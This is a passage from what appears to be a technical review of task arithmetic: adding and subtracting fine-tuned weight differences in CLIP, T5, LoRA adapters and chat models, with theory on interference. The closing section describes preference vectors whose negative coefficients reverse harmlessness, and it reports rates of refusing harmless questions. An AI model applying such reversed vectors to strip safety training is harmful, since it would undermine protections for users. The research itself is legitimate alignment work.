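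The difference in brackets should capture how Yelp's language differs from Amazon's. Adding it to the Amazon sentiment vector should then adapt that vector to Yelp. Ilharco and colleagues gave the sentiment vector one scaling coefficient and the two text vectors another, because a higher weight on sentiment worked better. They also ran the reverse experiment, with Amazon as the target.

| Target and model | Fine-tuned on the other site | Analogy | Fine-tuned on the target |
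|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, T5-small | 88.6% | 89.9% | 91.1% |
| Yelp, T5-base | 92.3% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| Yelp, T5-large | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| Amazon, T5-small | 87.9% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| Amazon, T5-base | 90.8% | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Amazon, T5-large | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.5% |

The analogy closed between a fifth and four fifths of the gap between the two fine-tuned models. The gaps were at most 2.5 points, because a model trained to judge sentiment on one site already does well on the other. The search over coefficients included the unaltered model from the other site (1 for the sentiment vector and 0 for the text vectors), so the analogy was unlikely to do worse than that model.

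In a second experiment, the missing data was a combination of subject and style, such as sketches of lions. CLIP's accuracy on these sketches rose when the vector for photographs of lions was added, the vector for photographs of dogs subtracted, and the vector for sketches of dogs added. Across four target groups and three models, the average gain was 3.4 points, similar to the gain from roughly a hundred labelled examples. Almost all of this came from sketches, which gained about 6 points on average. Photographs, most of which CLIP already classified correctly, gained about half a point.

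An analogy with kings and queens produced the most striking results. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on 50 pictures of queens with the class name "something", which made the class new to the model, and did the same with men and women. They then added the vector for men to the vector for queens and subtracted the vector for women. The largest model went from labelling no kings as "something" to labelling all of them that way, and its ImageNet accuracy fell by one point.

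This doesn't show that the model learned to recognise kings. Its other options were the 1,000 ImageNet classes, very few of which are kinds of people, so a model that labelled every portrait "king" would also score 100%. The vector for queens alone might have had the same effect, but Ilharco and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Same start, small steps

Entry-by-entry arithmetic requires the models to have the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The counterparts also need to play similar roles. If the first hidden unit detects stripes in one network and circles in another, adding their weights mixes two unrelated detectors. Ilharco and colleagues combined only models that started from the same pre-trained weights, which makes matching roles likely as long as fine-tuning doesn't move the weights too far.

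Low learning rates help to keep the change in weights small. When the researchers added vectors for handwritten digits and satellite photographs, raising the learning rate lowered the accuracy of the combined model faster than that of the two single-task models. A rate that seems harmless when a developer tests one model can therefore make its vector less useful for later arithmetic. LoRA adapters need rates about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does, so the same numerical values don't apply to them.

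The random seed and the length of training mattered less. Training five models on digits and five on satellite images, each with a different seed, and adding the vectors from every pair gave similar results. The direction of the vector settled early in training, and the accuracy of the sum levelled off after a few hundred of the 2,000 steps.

The researchers also found that vectors for different tasks were usually nearly perpendicular, and speculated that this is why they can be added with little interference.

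### Doing the arithmetic with LoRA

A LoRA adapter is already a difference from the base model, so step 2 of the procedure is unnecessary. The task vector contains the entries of (α/r)BA for each adapted matrix and zero for every other weight. However, developers store B and A separately, and arithmetic on these factors is not the same as arithmetic on their product.

Averaging the B and A factors of two adapters separately can cancel out identical updates. For example, if B and A are single numbers, one adapter could have the factors (1, 1) and the other (−1, −1). Both products are 1, so the average update should also be 1. Averaging the factors first gives (0, 0), and the product is 0.

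*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes the general problem. If a developer mixes the factors of two adapters with weights λ and 1 − λ, the product expands to

λ²B₁A₁ + (1 − λ)²B₂A₂ + λ(1 − λ)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

With λ = ½, each adapter's own update gets a weight of ¼ instead of ½. The last bracket contains cross terms, which pair the input directions of one adapter with the output directions of the other. An input that should activate only the second adapter also produces some of the first adapter's output, although neither adapter learned that connection.

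The cross terms do no harm if both adapters have the same A, because ½(B₁ + B₂)A is exactly the average of B₁A and B₂A. Adapters that start from the same random A and hardly change it come close to this case. This may be why averaging factors sometimes gives acceptable results, and *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (2023) even defines the addition of adapters as adding their matching factors. With adapters from different sources, it is safer to multiply first:

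W = W0 + λ₁(α₁/r₁)B₁A₁ + λ₂(α₂/r₂)B₂A₂

Each product keeps its own scaling factor α/r, which may differ between adapters. To scale an adapter by λ without merging it, a developer should multiply only one of its two matrices by λ, since scaling both would multiply the product by λ².

Reversing the sign of every number in an adapter leaves its weight update unchanged, because (−B)(−A) = BA. To subtract an adapter, the 2023 paper on composing modules therefore negates only B and keeps A as it is.

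The sum of two rank-r updates can have a rank of up to 2r. This makes no difference if the developer merges the sum into W0, which stays the same size whatever the rank of the update. To keep the sum as an adapter, the developer can place B₁ and B₂ side by side and stack A₁ on top of A₂. The product of the two larger matrices is exactly B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, but the adapter is twice as large as either original. *LoRI* (2025), which introduces a LoRA variant meant to reduce interference, reports that merging by concatenation interfered less than summing the factors separately.

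If the result has to stay at rank r, singular value decomposition gives the closest approximation to the summed or averaged update. *Latent Merger* (2026) uses this as a baseline for averaging adapters. The approximation can discard a weaker task entirely. Suppose one rank-1 update multiplies the first number of an input by 3 and another leaves the second number unchanged. Their sum has singular values 3 and 1, and the closest rank-1 matrix to it keeps the first update and drops the second.

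### Subtraction in later work

The results above are now mainly of historical interest, since CLIP, GPT-2 and T5 were a few years old even in 2022. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists a method that lowers ViT-L/14's target accuracy on the same eight image tasks to 3.7%, with 73.0% accuracy on ImageNet. The original subtraction left target accuracy at 19.0% and ImageNet accuracy at 72.9%. The newer method changes the fine-tuning so that task vectors interfere less with one another.

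*Unmerge* (2026) found that simply subtracting a task vector worked less well than newer methods at making image models forget chosen classes. It argues that this is because fine-tuning on the images to be forgotten also moves the model in directions it needs for other images.

The same lack of precision appears in language models. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) trained a LoRA adapter for Phi-3-small, a 7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on one text and subtracted it at full strength. A score for overlap with the original text fell by 56%, from 0.257 to 0.114. The score also fell by 42% on a closely related text (from 0.269 to 0.156) and by 21% on a less related one (from 0.194 to 0.154). The paper gives 52% for the closely related text, which doesn't match its own scores. Subtraction can evidently affect related material that was not in the training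 data, which is useful for removing a whole subject but harmful if a developer wants to remove only one text.

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) studies models that receive successive requests to forget something. According to its mathematical analysis, subtracting task vectors is less likely than gradient ascent to remove too much, but the losses in general performance still accumulate from request to request.

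### Addition in current language models

In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested addition on four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they took 12 fine-tuned versions published by others, merged random subsets of them, and measured average accuracy on 16 standard tests. They wanted to know whether the merged model would be better than its base model in general, whereas Ilharco and colleagues had tested whether it would keep each specialist's skill.

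| Versions merged by task arithmetic | Merges that beat the base model | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.11 points |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 points |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 points |
| 8 | 100% | +0.87 points |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 points |

Most of the fine-tuned versions were worse than their base model on these tests, but combining enough of them produced a slightly better one. Task arithmetic was the only one of six methods that did this reliably. Some of the newer methods, designed to reduce interference, made the models several points worse. These results seem to conflict with the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), which concludes that merged models keep their source models' skills most consistently when the tasks are related and the method takes interference into account. The first study used random collections of published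 models, whose tasks were probably related only occasionally.

Hitit and colleagues list a coefficient of 1 for every vector but also say that task arithmetic effectively averages the vectors, so it isn't clear how much each one contributed. The comparison behind their finding that merged models usually beat the best single version is also unreliable, because in their table 75% of the individual versions of one Qwen model score above the supposed best one.

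The choice of λ can determine whether a merge harms the model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) combined four LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Merging them naively, one after another, lowered accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 70.7% to 60.3%. Task arithmetic with a λ of 0.5 kept accuracy at 70.5%, which avoided most of the damage but did not improve on the unmodified model. When the set included a defective adapter, the loss from naive merging grew from 10.5 to 21.7 points, so it is worth testing each adapter alone before merging. Sound adapters can also interfere with each other. In *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025) describe interference as a significant concern when people train task vectors independently.

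Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, question whether choosing coefficients is the best use of held-out data. With two task vectors, every choice of coefficients gives a point on a plane through θ0, and with nine, a point in a nine-dimensional space. The model has millions or billions of other directions outside that space. The researchers instead used the held-out examples, a tenth of each training set, to train the merged weights directly.

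Training the weights worked better than using the best coefficients found, both for CLIP on nine image tasks and for small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models on four language tasks. In one CLIP model, training raised average accuracy by 17.7 points over plain task arithmetic. The component of the weight change outside the space spanned by the task vectors was 11 times as long as the component inside it, and applying only the latter gave no improvement. On the image tasks, even training the base model on the held-out examples worked better than plain task arithmetic with tuned coefficients.

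Adding the vectors was still worthwhile, because training from the merged model gave better results than training from the base model. In one test with two tasks and extremely little data, choosing coefficients worked better than training all the weights, which overfitted. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing between the two methods by how much data is available. With a reasonable number of examples, it is better to continue training from the sum of the task vectors than to use the sum as it is.

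## Why task vectors can be added, and when they interfere

The first-order approximation for activations also works for a model's outputs, which is one reason to expect that task vectors can be added. For a small change τ in the weights, the model's output for an input x is approximately

f(x; θ0 + τ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + τ·g(x)

where g(x), the gradient at θ0, lists how fast the output changes with each weight. With two task vectors, this becomes

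f(x; θ0 + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ f(x; θ0) + τ₁·g(x) + τ₂·g(x)

so together they change the output by the sum of what each does alone. Halving a vector halves its effect, and subtracting it reverses the effect.

The approximation can fail for larger steps. Suppose a model has two weights and outputs their product, θ₁θ₂. At (1, 1), the output is 1. The steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) each raise it by 1 on their own, but together they raise it by 3, because the output at (2, 2) is 4. With steps a tenth as long, each raises the output by 0.1, and together they raise it by 0.21. The separate effects shrink by a factor of 10, but the interaction between them shrinks by a factor of 100, from 1 to 0.01. This is probably why task arithmetic works better with low learning rates and small scaling coefficients.

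Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko looked for the range in which the linear approximation holds in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They moved the weights the same distance forwards and backwards along random directions and compared the changes in the model's error. Reversing the step reverses the sign of a linear effect but not of a curvature effect. The linear effect dominated when the typical change per weight was about 0.0001. Above that, curvature dominated and random moves damaged the model. The range also depended on the task, and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, curvature dominated at every scale.

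### Testing the linear explanation

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether the first-order approximation explains task arithmetic in CLIP. They fine-tuned three sizes of the model on the eight image tasks that Ilharco and colleagues had used, then applied the resulting task vectors to the linear approximation of the base model instead of the model itself. Accuracy on single tasks fell considerably, whereas it would have changed little if fine-tuning had stayed within the linear range.

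They next added all eight vectors, in both the real model and its linear approximation. They also fine-tuned the approximation directly, so that training could find vectors suited to it. The table gives the average accuracy on the eight tasks after addition. The figures in brackets are normalised by the accuracy of each method's own single-task models.

| Model | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
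| Base model | 48.4% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% (76.5%) | 75.5% (80.0%) | 85.1% (88.8%) |
| Same vectors in the linear approximation | 57.1% (81.9%) | 65.0% (85.2%) | 75.2% (90.0%) |
| Fine-tuning the linear approximation | 76.5% (85.4%) | 81.3% (86.0%) | 88.5% (93.5%) |

The real model beat the approximation by 10 to 14 points with the same task vectors, so task arithmetic must also use the non-linear part of the model. But the approximation kept a larger share of its single-task accuracy, which suggests that its vectors interfered less, though that accuracy was low to begin with. Fine-tuning the approximation itself removed most of this disadvantage, and the combined models then beat ordinary task arithmetic by 3.4 to 5.8 points.

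Subtraction improved even more than addition. In ViT-L/14, it lowered average accuracy on the target tasks to 7.9%, compared with 18.0% without linearisation, and ImageNet accuracy was 72.5% in both cases. However, the developer has to keep using the linearised model, which increases computation by a constant factor. The benefit for addition also shrinks as the models get larger, from 8.9 points of normalised accuracy in the smallest to 4.7 in the largest.

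### Weight disentanglement

If linearity doesn't explain task arithmetic, some other property has to. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call it weight disentanglement. Suppose each task t has its own set of inputs, Dₜ, and these sets don't overlap. A model is weight disentangled if, for scaling coefficients within some range,

f(x; θ0 + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ) = f(x; θ0 + λₜτₜ) for x in Dₜ

and the output is the same as the base model's for any x outside all the sets. The vector for handwritten digits can then change the outputs for digits in any way, linear or not, as long as it leaves satellite photographs and everything else alone. The definition concerns outputs and not accuracy, so a model can satisfy it and still do badly on every task. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) stresses that it is a property of a set of task vectors, and not of the model's function alone. Different ways of fine-tuning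 the same base model can therefore produce vectors that are more or less disentangled.

Real models satisfy the definition only approximately. To measure the error for two tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues count how often adding each task's vector changes the predictions on the other task's inputs, then sum the two rates. If the predictions change for 3% of digits and 5% of satellite photographs, the error is 0.08. In CLIP, the error was small near θ0 and grew once the coefficients exceeded 1, which fits the finding that the best coefficients for addition are usually below 1.

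Task vectors can interfere even when a model is linear in its weights, as Iurada and colleagues point out. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, task A has the input (1, 0) and task B has the input (1, 1). The task vector (1, 0) raises the output by 1 on both tasks, while (1, −1) raises it by 1 on task A and leaves task B unchanged. Each vector's effect on the output adds exactly to that of any other vector, but only (1, −1) changes task A without affecting task B. In a linearised model, disentanglement requires τₜ·g(x) to be zero for every input x that belongs to another task, where τₜ is the vector for task t and g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights.

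Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition test from random weights instead of pre-trained ones. Linearised versions of ViT-B/32 averaged 27.8% accuracy on single tasks, but the model with all eight vectors added scored 3.8%, below the random network's 5.3%. Effects add exactly in a linearised model, so the failure must come largely from each vector's effects on the other tasks' inputs. With pre-trained weights, the same procedure scored 76.5%. This suggests that pre-training gives the model the separation between tasks that addition relies on.

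Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found more direct signs of this separation. If the dot product of two inputs' gradients, g(x)·g(x′), is near zero whenever x and x′ come from different tasks, training on one task has little effect on the other. They split these dot products into independent patterns and found that the patterns a linearised CLIP model uses for aerial photographs were much stronger on those photographs than on pictures of cars. Patterns confined to one task's inputs are enough to prevent interference, but they are not always necessary, because effects on another task's inputs can also cancel each other out.

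### Perpendicular vectors

Ilharco and colleagues had suggested a simpler explanation, that task vectors add with little interference because they are nearly perpendicular. This can't be the whole explanation. In the model with the output θ₁θ₂, starting from (1, 1), the perpendicular steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) each increase the output by 1, but together they increase it by 3 instead of 2. The parallel steps (1, 0) and (2, 0) add without interference, increasing the output by 1 and 2 separately and by 3 together.

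To a first approximation, whether adding the first task's vector, τ₁, interferes with the second task depends on the angle between τ₁ and the gradients of the model's outputs on the second task's inputs. This is related to the angle between τ₁ and the second task's vector, τ₂. If a linearised model is trained by plain gradient descent, τ₂ is a weighted sum of the output gradients for the second task's training examples, so τ₁·τ₂ is the same weighted sum of τ₁'s effects on those outputs. If the two vectors are perpendicular, that sum is zero, but τ₁ may still change individual outputs. With equal weights, for example, a change of +1 on one example and −1 on another would cancel in the sum.

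A small angle between two task vectors is a warning sign that they may interfere, but a right angle isn't strong evidence that they won't, because vectors with hundreds of millions of entries are nearly perpendicular unless something aligns them.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found severe interference between tasks that looked almost independent. In a small transformer trained on four tasks with digit sequences, they found the few directions that dominated each task's gradients. The overlap between tasks averaged 0.11, where 1 would mean identical subspaces. This is low, but far above the 0.00006 expected of random subspaces, so the tasks still shared some structure. After further training on one task alone, exact-match accuracy on the worst-affected other task fell by 56 to 95 percentage points, even for pairs with an overlap below 0.10. This training lasted 10,000 steps, which is a far more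 drastic change than adding a scaled task vector usually is.

### Cross-task linearity

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found a different kind of linearity. They took two models fine-tuned from the same base on different tasks, averaged the weights, and compared the activations of the averaged model with the average of the two models' activations. These were approximately equal in the layers they examined:

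h(½θ₁ + ½θ₂) ≈ ½h(θ₁) + ½h(θ₂)

The same held for unequal mixtures. The researchers checked both the direction and the length of the activations, in small image classifiers, CLIP and T5. For task arithmetic, the rule means that adding λ(τ₁ + τ₂) to a model produces roughly the average of the activations produced by adding 2λτ₁ and 2λτ₂ separately. If this also holds at the final layer, averaging weights is much like averaging outputs, which would explain why Ilharco and colleagues found a close match between adding vectors and running both models as an ensemble.

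This is compatible with Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned CLIP models don't behave linearly, because the two groups tested different things. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues predicted the fine-tuned model from the slope at θ0, while Zhou and colleagues compared a mixture of two fine-tuned models with the models themselves. The slope at θ0 can be a poor guide to the fine-tuned models even when the path between those models is nearly linear.

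Zhou and colleagues also derive a limit on the error for a single output. If the mixture gives weight p to one model and 1 − p to the other, the error is at most

½p(1 − p) × curvature × (distance between the models)²

plus terms that matter only for large steps. For the output θ₁θ₂, the average of the weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) is (1.5, 1.5), which gives 2.25. The average of the two outputs is 2, so the error is 0.25. The curvature here is 1 and the squared distance is 2, so the limit is ⅛ × 1 × 2, which is also 0.25. Averaging should therefore work well when the fine-tuned models are close together in a region where the output curves only slightly.

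In small image classifiers, the linearity was stronger with more pre-training and with fine-tuning data that resembled the pre-training data. The length of fine-tuning and the similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks made much less difference.

One experiment tested whether averaged activations support both tasks by averaging the activations of two edited CLIP models at one layer and passing the result through the remaining layers of the base model. This combination did comparably well on both tasks. Using activations from only one edited model gave good performance only on that model's task. Subtracting a task's activation difference at one layer sharply reduced accuracy on that task, while accuracy on the pre-training task stayed nearly constant.

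Zhou and colleagues describe weight disentanglement as roughly a consequence of cross-task linearity. Their theorem splits the model's output into one term for each task vector, which explains why the effects add. It doesn't show that a task's term vanishes on other tasks' inputs, so it doesn't explain why each effect stays within its own task. The proof also relies on a conjecture that if two models each have this linear relation to a third, they have it to each other. Zhou and colleagues leave large language models to future work.

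### When addition provably works

In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Hongkang Li and colleagues prove results for a non-linear transformer with one layer and one attention head. Every task is a yes-or-no question, and the answer depends on whether tokens with the task's characteristic pattern outnumber tokens with the opposite pattern. The dot product of two tasks' patterns, ρ, measures how the tasks are related. If ρ is positive, learning one task helps with the other. If it is zero, the tasks are unrelated, and if it is negative, they conflict.

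The combined model is θ0 + τ₁ + λτ₂. For unrelated or aligned tasks, it does well on both if λ is at least slightly more than 1 − ρ. Unrelated tasks (ρ = 0) need the second vector at about full strength. With a ρ of 0.5, about half strength is enough, because the first vector already provides part of what the second task needs. The error on the first task can grow with λ, so λ shouldn't be too large. For conflicting tasks, no λ was found that works for both.

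Removing the second task while keeping the first requires λ to be zero or negative if the tasks are unrelated, and negative within limits if they conflict. If the tasks are aligned, removal becomes harder as ρ grows and fails when they are nearly the same.

One experiment tested this with a pre-trained image model that had to tell odd digits from even ones. The digits were coloured so that colour was a useful clue in the first task. In the second task, colour was irrelevant, a similar clue or the reverse clue. The table gives the accuracies at the best λ for each goal.

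| Relation between tasks | Goal | Best λ | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Do both | 1.4 | 91.8% | 88.4% |
| Unrelated | Remove the second | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Aligned | Do both | 0.2 | 95.6% | 92.5% |
| Aligned | Remove the second | 0.0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Conflicting | Do both | 0.6 | 79.5% | 62.5% |
| Conflicting | Remove the second | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

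The pattern matches the theorems. The model that scored 5.0%, far below guessing, has most likely learned to follow colour, which gives the wrong answer on nearly every digit in the second task. As with CLIP's digits after subtraction, such a low score doesn't mean that the model can no longer separate the two classes.

A third theorem covers new tasks. The new pattern has dot products γ₁, γ₂ and so on with the old patterns, which are perpendicular to one another. The theorem guarantees success if the sum of λᵢγᵢ and the sum of λᵢγᵢ² are both at least slightly above 1, and no coefficient λᵢ is too large. For example, if γ₁ and γ₂ are both 0.6 and both coefficients equal λ, the sums are 1.2λ and 0.72λ, so λ has to be above about 1.4. The analogies that Ilharco and colleagues tested are different, because they apply the relation between one pair of tasks to another pair.

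In another experiment with coloured digits, the researchers estimated γ₁ at 0.79 and γ₂ at −0.64. Coefficients of 1.2 and −0.6 worked best and gave 91.7% accuracy on the new task, compared with 88.1% for the first task's vector alone and 92.2% for training on the new task. With these estimates and coefficients, the second sum is only 0.51, but the theorem requires 1. When comparing the theorem with the experiment, the researchers lowered this threshold to just above 0.2 because the margin between the classes may be smaller in practice. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the result doesn't contradict it. However, developers can't use the theorem to calculate the best coefficients.

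The theorems also start from random weights, so their base model can't do any of the tasks. For unrelated tasks, the removal theorem allows a λ of zero, so leaving out the second vector counts as removing its task. The theorem doesn't show that subtraction can delete an ability the base model already has.

The random start also makes the result on addition seem to conflict with experiments by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, in which addition failed completely from random weights. The likely reason for the difference is that the small model receives each task's pattern ready-made in its input tokens. In a deep network, earlier layers have to learn to separate such patterns, which may be what pre-training contributes. Having one clean pattern per task also explains why the paper found that a rank-1 update can closely approximate each task vector. Several patterns per task would require a higher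 rank.

### Task directions that move

A task vector has a fixed direction, but the directions that are useful for a task can change as the model trains. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found this when they made models forget a task and then recover it. To recover the task in the small transformer, they retrained the model on all four of the digit tasks for up to 100 steps.

If each task had a fixed subspace, training within that subspace should recover a forgotten task. The researchers measured the main gradient directions for the forgotten task and restricted every recovery step to them. Exact-match accuracy reached 0.10 with directions measured at the start of recovery and 0.07 with directions measured before the forgetting, compared with 0.30 for unrestricted training. Meanwhile, the overlap between the task's current main directions and its original ones fell from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17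 after 100 steps.

In the LoRA experiments on DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2, the subspace from the first 10 of 50 steps contained 77% of the recovery movement, measured by squared length. The subspace from the first 20 steps contained around 90%. The task's gradient directions at the start of recovery contained only about 15%, and those from before the forgetting contained about 2%.

The 77% is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the first ten steps are part of the movement. Even if all 50 steps were equally long and perpendicular to one another, the first ten would contain 20% of it. The result also requires starting the recovery, so no one can use it to find a good direction in advance.

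An appendix result points the other way. Restricting LoRA training to the task's gradient directions produced a gain of 0.052, almost as much as the 0.060 from unrestricted training. Restricting it to the subspace of the first ten recovery steps produced a gain of only 0.012. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko consider restricted training too artificial to support conclusions about geometry. But their main evidence from the small transformer includes a very similar test, so it seems inconsistent to rely on one and dismiss the other. The measured drift is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on either test.

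The evidence from larger models is weaker still. A few dozen gradients can span only a few dozen directions, so their rank will look low in a model with billions of weights whatever the task. The control used random vectors of the same length in place of the gradients. The MLP gradients had a clearly lower rank than the random vectors in Qwen2.5-3B, but almost the same rank in Qwen2.5-7B.

For task arithmetic, the drift matters most when vectors come from different starting points. Vectors that all start from θ0 can be added even if the training path wasn't straight, because each vector depends only on where the path ended. But a vector computed at θ0 may no longer suit a model that has had more training. In the GPT-2 experiments, learning two tasks one after the other also worked badly. Accuracy on the worse of the two tasks was between 0 and 0.21, compared with between 0.41 and 0.94 when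 the model was trained on both together.

### Methods for reducing interference

TIES-merging, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with conflicts between individual weights after training:

1. In each task vector, keep the largest entries (typically the top 20%) and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining entries and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the non-zero entries that have this sign.
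4. Multiply the result by a scaling coefficient and add it to θ0.

Suppose that three task vectors have the entries +0.5, −0.2 and +0.3 for the same weight, and all three survive the first step. Their sum is +0.6, so the method chooses the positive sign, drops −0.2 and averages the other two to get 0.4. A plain average would give 0.2, because the negative entry cancels part of the positive ones. The method gives the two positive tasks the average of their own entries, but its result is 0.6 away from the third task's entry, compared with 0.4 for the plain average. The method also treats each weight separately, although interference depends on τ·g(x), which is a sum over all the weights. A disagreement in sign may do no harm if the weight hardly affects the outputs.

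Iurada and colleagues try to prevent interference during fine-tuning instead. Their method, TaLoS, trains only the weights to which the base model's outputs are least sensitive and freezes the rest. It measures sensitivity to each weight by averaging the squared rate at which the log-probability of an answer changes as the weight changes. If the gradients for other tasks are close to zero at the trained weights, τ·g(x) will be small on those tasks' inputs.

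This would normally require data from all the other tasks. But when the researchers removed the 10% of weights that were least sensitive on one task, the model kept its accuracy on the others too. The same weights are apparently unimportant for many tasks, so a developer can find them with data from a single task. A model can still learn a task by changing only these weights, possibly because training pushes their many tiny effects in the direction that helps that task. The effects may then add up on that task but not on others, where they have no reason to line up.

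Other methods add a penalty to the fine-tuning of linearised models. One of them, τJp regularisation, penalises the product of the task vector and the gradients, which should be zero on other tasks' inputs. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) has the same aim but uses a matrix that summarises the curvature for the other tasks, so training doesn't need their data.

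Developers can also merge singular vectors instead of separate weights. They split each task's update to a matrix into singular vectors, keep the strongest ones and make the directions from different tasks perpendicular before adding them. Suppose two tasks have rank-1 updates with input directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine similarity is 0.6. An input along the first direction then triggers the second update at 60% of its full strength. If the developers rotate both directions apart by the same angle until they are perpendicular, the same input triggers the first update at 95% and the second at 32%. Some interference remains because the inputs haven't moved.

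In their work on difference vectors, Wang and colleagues compare how well several methods perform subtraction on the eight CLIP tasks, with the same limit on lost ImageNet accuracy as Ilharco and colleagues. The table gives the average accuracy on the target tasks, so lower is better.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.1% | 55.5% | 64.9% | 75.5% |
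| Task arithmetic | 24.0% | 21.3% | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| TIES-merging | 21.8% | 24.3% | 26.6% | 74.4% |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 10.9% | 11.3% | 7.9% | 72.5% |
| Linearised fine-tuning with τJp | 6.7% | 4.7% | 3.7% | 73.0% |

The methods that limit effects on other inputs during training did much better than those that only edit the vector afterwards. This comparison is a poor test of TIES-merging because, with only one vector to subtract, there are no signs to reconcile and only its first step has any effect. TIES-merging also kept more ImageNet accuracy in ViT-L/14, so part of its weaker result may come from a smaller edit. But when Hitit and colleagues combined several vectors in language models, some methods designed to reduce interference also did worse than plain task arithmetic.

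The benchmark for adding task vectors is the accuracy of a separate model fine-tuned for each task. Ilharco and colleagues' separately fine-tuned ViT-L/14 models averaged 94.0%. In tests by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, plain addition reached 85.1% and addition with linearised models reached 88.5%. Even with linearised models, the combined model makes nearly twice as many errors as the separate ones. The gap is wider for smaller models.

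Wang and colleagues narrowed the gap to about 3 points, reaching 90.8% with ViT-L/14, by repeatedly adjusting a separate coefficient for each block of weights without using labels. With labelled examples from every task, their combined ViT-B/32 slightly outperformed the separate models. But this requires the developer to have labelled data for all the tasks in one place, and avoiding that was one of the main reasons to add task vectors.

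## Weight directions for preferences, safety and misaligned behaviour

Weight disentanglement assumes that each task has its own inputs, such as digits or satellite photographs. A trait like harmlessness has no inputs of its own because it concerns how a model answers every prompt. A vector for such a trait should therefore change answers to all prompts, and the side effects to look for are changes in the model's other traits and abilities. Ilharco and colleagues reduced toxicity in GPT-2 by subtracting a task vector from its weights. Later researchers have tried broader traits in larger chat models.

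### Preference vectors

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, built separate directions for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their dataset has two answers to each prompt, with labels for which answer is more helpful and which is more harmless. They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the other one. The procedure has three steps:

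1. Train four models from the same instruction-tuned model, θ0. One learns to prefer the more helpful answers, one the less helpful, one the more harmless and one the more harmful. Swapping the labels provides the data for the opposite preferences.
2. Subtract the weights of opposite models to get two preference vectors, φ₁ = θ(helpful) − θ(unhelpful) and φ₂ = θ(harmless) − θ(harmful).
3. Add both to the starting model, each with its own scaling coefficient: θ = θ0 + λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂.

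Subtracting the weights of two models trained towards opposite behaviours removes whatever both learned, such as the style of the dataset's answers. Suppose the helpful model's weights move by (3, 1) from θ0 and the unhelpful model's by (−3, 1). The difference is (6, 0), so the shared second entry disappears. The toxicity experiment did not use a pair of opposite models.

In three Llama and Mistral models with 3 to 8 billion weights, the task vectors of models trained on opposite preferences had cosines between −0.47 and −0.71. Liang and colleagues conclude that opposite vectors contain different information and that both are worth using. On Llama-3.1-8B, the preference vectors scored 2.00 for helpfulness and 3.25 for harmlessness on automatic preference models, compared with 1.45 and 1.27 for the helpful and harmless task vectors alone. But if opposite task vectors are about equally long,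 these cosines make their difference, the preference vector, 1.7 to 1.85 times as long as either one, so some of the gain may come from taking a bigger step.

Preference vectors from three random seeds pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.999, although this doesn't show that another harmlessness dataset would give the same direction. With PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the separate task vectors still had cosines of 0.87 to 0.93 between seeds, but the preference vectors had cosines of only 0.26 and 0.21. Most of what the PPO runs consistently learned must have been common to opposite models, so subtracting one task vector from the other removed it.

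### Changing the coefficients

Liang and colleagues varied both coefficients between −1 and 1 on Llama-3.1-8B. Helpfulness and harmlessness changed smoothly in the intended directions, and negative coefficients reversed the effects. Developers still have to find good coefficients by trial. The researchers chose 1 for both, where the scores were near their peak.

The table compares the result with four other ways of training the same model for both preferences. Reward Soup and Safe-RLHF use reinforcement learning, while the other two train directly on preference pairs. GPT-4o scored the answers, and higher scores are better.

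| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless questions refused | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% | 31 hours |
| Safe-RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% | 19 hours |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5% | 1 hour |
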